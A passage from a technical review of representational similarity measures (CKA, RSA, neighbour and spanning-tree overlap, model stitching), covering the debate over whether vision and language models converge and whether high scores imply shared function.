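| Different vision models | 62% |
| Vision and language models | 27% |
| Chance | 10% |

As Koepke and colleagues had found, the overlap was nearly stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the inputs. The two papers agree on the facts, and the table supports both. With a fixed number of neighbours, a larger test set compares the models on closer neighbours, but this lowers the score only if the models agree less on those. Two language models that differ only in their random seed agree about as well on close neighbours as on distant ones, whereas vision and language models agree less well on close ones.

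Agreement also depends on the layer. Taking vision features from the last layer instead of the middle one raised the overlap with language models from 0.043 to 0.144 on 1,024 inputs. The overlap still fell as the test set grew.

### What vision and language models share

Koepke and colleagues used class-labeled photographs from ImageNet to find out where vision and language models agree. The similarity between vision and language models was 83% to 92% of the similarity between different vision models when measured with CKA, but only 51% to 58% with RSA.

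The largest principal components, which dominate CKA, are what the models have in common. RSA between vision and language models was 0.75 with only the three largest components of each model, compared with 0.55 with all the components. The smaller components weren't noise, because each model used them consistently. Longer captions helped at first, but the gain levelled off at 100 to 250 words.

This result is compatible with Gröger and colleagues' finding that similarity survives in local measures but not in global ones. Their finding concerns how similarity changes as language models improve, while this one concerns how high it is. Koepke and colleagues also argue that ten neighbours among about 1,000 inputs measure broad categories, so what Gröger and colleagues call local agreement is itself coarse.

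### Spanning trees

Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them, so either property could explain why their trends differ. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the effects of these two properties with a measure that is global but ignores exact distances.

The measure uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. A tree for n inputs has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees. For all 204 pairs of vision and language models, the score was significantly above chance after calibration, and it generally rose with model size. The score's rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968.

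You and colleagues then counted shared neighbours and shared links less if the two models disagreed on their length. After rescaling the distances in each model, they multiplied each shared link by

exp(−|ln(D₁/D₂)|/τ),

where D₁ and D₂ are its lengths in the two models and τ sets the tolerance. If the lengths differ by 10%, the link keeps 91% of its weight when τ is 1, 39% when τ is 0.1 and almost none when τ is 0.01. At these three settings, neighbour overlap kept 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value, and tree overlap kept 83%, 35% and 5.5%.

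A stricter rule has to lower the score, so the drop alone is weak evidence. The trend with model size also flattened for both neighbours and trees, which is more informative. You et al. conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them. They found the same pattern in 143 pairs of video and language models.

Shi and colleagues object that a minimum spanning tree is less global than it looks, because it always links each input to its nearest neighbour. If a tree left out one of these links, adding it would create a loop containing a longer link from the same input. Removing the longer link would then give a shorter tree, so the original tree wasn't the shortest.

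In the models studied, about 88% of the shared links connected an input to its nearest neighbour, so tree overlap mostly repeats neighbour overlap computed with one neighbour. This would explain much of the 0.968 correlation. Nearest-neighbour links make up about 85% of each tree, so they are only slightly more likely to be shared than other links.

The remaining links join separate groups of inputs, so they are the ones that test global agreement. In at least 93% of pairs of a vision model and a language model, the two models shared more of these links than expected by chance. Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that this overlap grows with model size. There is some global agreement, then, but the evidence that it increases is much weaker than the evidence for nearest neighbours.

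### Disagreements about models and about measures

Much of this dispute is about how to measure similarity. Whether the nearest 1% of inputs counts as local or coarse is a matter of terminology, and the papers agree that overlap at this scale tends to be higher for more capable language models, at least among the older ones. Comparing spanning trees also gives largely the same evidence as comparing nearest neighbours.

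The disagreement over distances could also have come from the measures. Two models might rank all distances in the same order but scale them differently, as when one model compresses large distances. They would then have identical neighbours and spanning trees but a lower CKA. Shi and colleagues tested this by looking for a single increasing curve that converts one model's squared distances into the other's. The best curve explained about 0.1% or less of the discrepancy beyond what a straight line explained, so the vision and language models do arrange the inputs differently.

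The evidence doesn't settle whether global similarity grows with model ability. On 187 pairs of models, Shi and colleagues found that calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and language-model rank only from 0.50 to 0.40, a much smaller drop than Gröger and colleagues report. For debiased CKA, the two groups used the same estimator, but calibration lowered the correlation from 0.65 to −0.01 in one study and from 0.37 to 0.36 in the other. The sets of models differed, and Shi and colleagues didn't include the largest LLaMA model, but they couldn't explain why the results differed.

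Size may not be the main cause of convergence. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) compares ordinary language models with a text model that learns to predict the representation of one view of its input from another, instead of predicting the next word. With well-chosen views, a model of this kind with 109 million parameters matched all six vision models tested more closely than language models with up to 72 billion parameters did. A score that rises with size within a family of language models therefore doesn't show that a close match requires a large or wide model.

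*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what the models converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that relying on the Platonic hypothesis risks mistaking a spurious correlation for a genuine representation, and that a stronger version would have to address how a model uses its representations to perform a task.

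## Does a high score mean that two layers do the same work?

A high or low score is not enough to establish whether two layers do the same work, because RSA and CKA compare how the layers arrange a set of inputs. The work a layer does also depends on which features of the input it responds to and what information the rest of the network can extract from it.

### Deleting components until the score changes

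One way to test a similarity measure is to damage a layer and see when the score changes. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, did this with the last layer of BERT, which has 768 neurons. They deleted its principal components, smallest first, and compared what remained with the original. They counted a change in the score as detectable once it exceeded the usual difference between networks trained from different random weights. They also trained linear probes to tell positive sentences from negative ones. With the layer intact, the probes were right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

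| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |

By the time CKA detected a change, only about 23 components were left and the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) found an average threshold of 99% for CKA in a similar test on ResNet-18, an image network.

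The eigenvalue formula for CKA explains this. For a layer and a copy that keeps only some of its components, it reduces to

CKA = √(Σ λ² over the kept components / Σ λ² over all components).

Suppose the eigenvalues are 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Deleting every component except the largest removes 39% of the variance but leaves CKA at 0.96. Deleting only the largest component lowers CKA to 0.28. *Geometric Stability* (2026) measured 0.273 in a similar simulation.

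PWCCA responds earlier, but it also responds to differences that matter little. By this measure, layer 7 of one BERT model was further from layer 7 of a model with a different random seed than from any other layer of the first model.

### Different features, same distances

Imagine that one network responds only to how shiny an object is and another only to an object's shape. If the test images show balloons, light bulbs and dogs, both networks will represent balloons as similar to light bulbs and different from dogs, so RSA will give them a high score although they have no feature in common. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) call this a mimic effect and built networks that show it in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*.

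They trained one image network, VGG-16, on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and others on copies with one added pixel whose position indicated the category. The networks trained on the altered copies classified images perfectly when the pixel was present but did little better than chance without it. The ordinary network ignored the pixel.

In one version, the researchers chose the pixel positions so that categories far apart in the ordinary network also had pixels far apart in the image. On images with the pixel, the RSA score between this network and the ordinary one was about as high as between two ordinary networks. When the pixel positions didn't follow the ordinary network's distances, the score was much lower. The score was also low for every version when the test images had no added pixel.

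A network that relied on a small added patch matched recordings from the monkey inferior temporal cortex as well as a normally trained network did. The researchers had again copied the distances from the system they wanted to match, in this case the recordings. For a comparison with human brain scans, they used only the hierarchy of categories, placing the pixels for faces near those for bodies and far from those for inanimate objects. The resulting network matched the scans as well as a normally trained one did.

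This last result matters most for ordinary research, because many features of real photographs follow the same hierarchy. Cats resemble dogs more than they resemble aeroplanes in shape, colour and texture, so a network that uses any one of these could arrange the categories in much the same way. Dujmović and colleagues don't show that such confounds explain any published match between networks and brains, which would require identifying the confound.

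If a representation consists only of its similarity relations, as some philosophers hold, then the pixel network and the ordinary network represent the test images alike. But their agreement disappears when the images change. Real models also differ in how well their similarities carry over to new images. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that they carried over better for self-supervised vision models, which learn without labels, than for image classifiers or models trained on images and text.

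### Same classification, low score

In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) studied the opposite case. They moved the activations of some inputs without changing how a classifier would label them. If the next layer's weights are at right angles to the direction of the move, that layer's output doesn't change.

Suppose a share ρ of the inputs stays in place and the rest move a distance c in one direction. As c grows, nearly all the variation in the altered layer comes from the gap between the two groups. Davari and colleagues prove that CKA with the original layer then approaches

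[ρ/(1 − ρ)] × (‖m‖²/E) × √PR,

where m is the average activation vector of the inputs that stay, E is the average squared length of all the activation vectors, and PR is the original layer's participation ratio. All of these describe the original layer after centring.

Moving one input has the same effect after centring as moving all the others the opposite way, so ρ is 1/n. If that input's vector has a typical length, the limit is √PR/(n − 1), which is also the chance baseline for comparing the original layer with one whose effective dimension is 1. With 10,000 inputs and a participation ratio of 20, the limit is 0.0004, even though 9,999 of the inputs haven't moved relative to one another.

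Only an extreme outlier does this. In the same example, the input has to move about 60 times the typical length of an activation vector before CKA falls to 0.5. Davari and colleagues also had to move an input far in a real network, but CKA fell much sooner when they moved a whole class. In the last layer before the output of a CIFAR-10 network, they moved one class without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA fell to nearly 0, but the same linear classifier labelled more than 90% of the images correctly both before and after the move.

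They then retrained a network to produce a chosen heatmap of CKA scores between its layers while keeping its outputs close to the original ones. Accuracy was 85.9% originally, 85.5% after they made all the layers look alike in the heatmap, and 85.4% after they made them look different. They also produced heatmaps in the shape of a Christmas tree and a sword, and accuracy never fell below 85.3%.

Davari and colleagues also used this method on ResNet-34 networks of two, four and five times the standard width, retraining them to have the heatmap of a standard-width network. The patterns typical of wide networks disappeared, while accuracy went from 93.9% to 93.3% at two times the standard width, from 93.7% to 94.1% at four times and from 93.7% to 93.2% at five times. Wide networks therefore don't need those patterns to perform well, which fits the earlier finding that a training penalty can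 remove blocks without reducing accuracy.

Ordinary training doesn't optimize a network to produce a chosen heatmap, so these experiments show what is possible rather than what is common. Retraining may also have changed what individual layers do, since only the network's final outputs had to stay the same. Davari and colleagues advise particular caution when using CKA on models whose training history is unknown, such as pretrained models downloaded from the internet, but they don't reject the method.

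### What CKA implies about readouts

CKA has a precise meaning based on what a linear readout can extract from a layer. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, derive it by considering many possible tasks, each of which assigns a target value z(i) to every input i. For each layer, they fit a linear readout, which is a weighted sum of the neurons' activations, to the targets, with a penalty on large weights.

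1. With this penalty, the best weight for each neuron is proportional to the dot product of its activations with the targets. The readout's output for input i is then proportional to Σⱼ K(i, j) z(j) for one layer and Σⱼ L(i, j) z(j) for the other, where K and L are the centred Gram matrices.
2. The agreement between the two readouts is the sum, over all inputs, of the product of their outputs.
3. If the targets are random and independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, products of different targets average to zero. The average agreement is therefore Σ K(i, j) L(i, j), the overlap in the numerator of CKA.

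Dividing by the size of each layer's own readouts gives CKA. CKA is therefore a normalised average over random tasks, so it can hide complete disagreement on one of them. This happens in the four-input example, where CKA is 0.71. The readouts are in the order cat, dog, car, truck.

| Task | Readout from layer A | Readout from layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog 1, car and truck −1 | 4, 4, −4, −4 | 4, 4, −4, −4 |
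| Cat and car 1, dog and truck −1 | 4, −4, 4, −4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The layers agree perfectly on which inputs are animals, but layer B is useless for the other task. For a real comparison, Harvey and colleagues show how to use the eigenvalues of (KL + LK)/2 to find the tasks on which the layers agree most and least.

Random tasks are also unlike most real ones because they assign unrelated targets to two photographs of the same dog, which would usually have the same label in a useful task. If a researcher cares about a particular task, it makes more sense to compare the two readouts on that task.

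Other measures correspond to other penalties. Penalising the size of the readout's output instead of its weights gives the average squared correlation from CCA, which is why small components count fully in CCA. A small Procrustes distance guarantees that the average difference between readouts is also small, but the reverse holds only when the difference between the two Gram matrices is concentrated in a few directions.

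*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) finds a similar asymmetry with its own similarity measure. As the score approached 1, so did the probability that two representations supported nearly equal accuracy. But many pairs with low scores also supported nearly equal accuracy. A high CKA score doesn't give the same assurance, because CKA can stay near 1 after a layer has lost most of its components.

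### Joining two networks

Model stitching directly tests whether one network can use another's layer. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced it in 2015, and *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) developed it into a way of comparing representations.

The researcher freezes the front of one trained network and the back of another, then trains a simple map between them on the task, as Csiszárik and colleagues did in the earlier experiment. For convolutional networks, the map is usually linear and mixes channels in the same way at every image position. The stitching penalty is the joined network's error on new inputs minus the error of the network that supplied the back.

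Stitching and CKA can lead to different conclusions. Bansal and colleagues compared a CIFAR-10 network trained with labels to one trained by SimCLR, a self-supervised method. CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, but the stitching penalty was at most 3%.

One reason is that stitching can ignore features the task doesn't need. Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, and we add 1,000 neurons that carry only noise of the same variance. Even with unlimited inputs, CKA between the old layer and the new one is √(100/1,100), or 0.30, but a stitching map can give the extra neurons a weight of zero.

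The result of stitching also depends on which network supplies the front layers. Performance improved when Bansal and colleagues joined the front of a wide ResNet-18 to the back of a narrower one, but not when they did the reverse. CKA between networks of a quarter and twice the standard width was 0.7 to 0.9, but these scores don't measure which network has the better features.

The two approaches are related. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proves that kernel alignment can be used to bound the error after stitching.

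### When stitching succeeds too easily

A low penalty shows that the back of one network can do its task with the output of another's front, but not that the two layers are alike. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, joined layers at different depths in small residual networks. Accuracy could be high even when the front ended at a much later layer than the one it replaced. They suggest that the map produces activations that differ from those the back normally receives but lead to similar answers.

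This is easy if the front has already separated the classes. In a ten-class task, the map only has to send each class to some region that the back labels correctly, so it can discard all the variation within a class. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) likewise notes that a successful map can ignore natural variation in the receiving network's activations.

When Csiszárik and colleagues trained their maps, CKA between the mapped activations and the receiving network's own activations fell as the joined network improved. They also stitched a network to itself and trained the map to lower CKA while preserving accuracy. CKA dropped below 0.7 with almost no loss of accuracy.

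Stitching might not reveal that Dujmović and colleagues' network relies on the added pixel either. On images with that pixel, the network's last layers separate the categories perfectly, so a map could probably connect them to the later layers of an ordinary network. The joined network should fail on images without the pixel, so stitching, like RSA, depends on testing with suitable inputs.

Wider layers give the map more freedom. A linear map between two layers of 64 neurons has 4,096 weights, and one between two layers of 1,024 has about a million. If a dense layer has at least as many neurons as there are training inputs, the map can rearrange those inputs freely enough that the joined network could fit the training data whatever the front had learned, so only its accuracy on new inputs would be informative. The risk of overfitting is smaller in convolutional networks, because every image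 position provides another example for the same weights.

Csiszárik and colleagues found that stitching worked better in wider versions of ResNet-20. Wider networks may have more similar layers, but the map also had more weights, and the experiment doesn't show which explains the result. The number of weights can't explain why Bansal and colleagues' results depended on direction, though, because a map from a wide layer to a narrow one has as many weights as one in the opposite direction.

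The standard control is to stitch in an untrained front. Bansal and colleagues found that this gave a high penalty, especially at later layers, so their maps weren't solving the task alone. When they retrained the whole back of the network instead of training only a simple map, the test no longer reliably distinguished a trained front from an untrained one. A comparison across widths needs an untrained control at each width and, ideally, the same limit on the map's rank at every width. Csiszárik and colleagues found that at ranks 4, 8 and 16, maps trained on the task beat maps fitted to reproduce the activations, which suggests that the directions with the most variance aren't always the most useful.

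### Comparing scores with behaviour

If a similarity measure captures function, networks it rates as less similar should differ more in what they can do. Ding and colleagues tested this on large sets of BERT models. In each test, they took the most accurate representation as a reference, then correlated each other representation's distance from it with the difference in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations.

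| What varied | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth and random seed | Sentiment (probe) | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Deleted components and random seed | Sentiment (probe) | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Inference with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Inference with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
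| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Inference with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

All three measures tracked the large differences between layers at different depths. They did much worse when the models differed only in their random seeds. The misleading-overlap test was easier than the last two tests, possibly because accuracy on it ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. For image networks tested on corrupted photographs, the correlations were 0.06 for Procrustes distance and 0.04 for CKA.

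Probes measure what information is available in a layer, but the network may not use that information. *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* therefore removes groups of neurons and measures how the network's own performance changes. Klabunde and colleagues describe a test of this kind on ImageNet networks, in which Procrustes distance and CKA followed the changes in performance more closely than CCA-based measures did.

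Researchers disagree about whether behaviour is the right standard. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, judge measures by how well they correspond to function. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) instead judges them by whether they separate models with different architectures or training methods. These standards can conflict when, for example, a convolutional network and a transformer give the same answers by different means. A measure that separates the two would do badly by the first standard and well by the second.

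*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* found that the correspondence between similarity scores and models' task behaviour also varied across image datasets.

### What would support a claim about mechanism

A high CKA score is reasonable initial evidence that two networks recognise animals in the same way at a certain layer, but a researcher would need several other tests to rule out alternative explanations.

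1. Add a measure that large components dominate less, such as Procrustes distance or neighbour overlap. If it disagrees with CKA, check for a few extreme inputs or a single dominant direction.
2. Repeat the comparison on images that separate features which usually occur together, such as animals with the texture of other objects. Dujmović and colleagues recommend building a dissimilarity matrix for each hypothesis, for example one based only on brightness, and comparing the layers with each.
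3. Stitch the networks in both directions with the simplest map that works, and use untrained fronts as controls. Test the joined networks on the altered images too.
4. Change the same feature inside both networks, for example by removing the direction that carries texture, and compare the effects on their answers.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) uses a stricter version of the stitching test. It constructs inputs that the front network represents the same way as ordinary test images, then checks how the joined network handles them. On these inputs, CKA and stitching could give considerably different results.

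The fourth test comes closest to testing mechanism because it shows what each network uses as well as what its layers contain. If removing texture changes one network's answers but not the other's, the two networks recognise animals differently, even if their layers have a CKA of 0.95 and can be stitched together without any loss.
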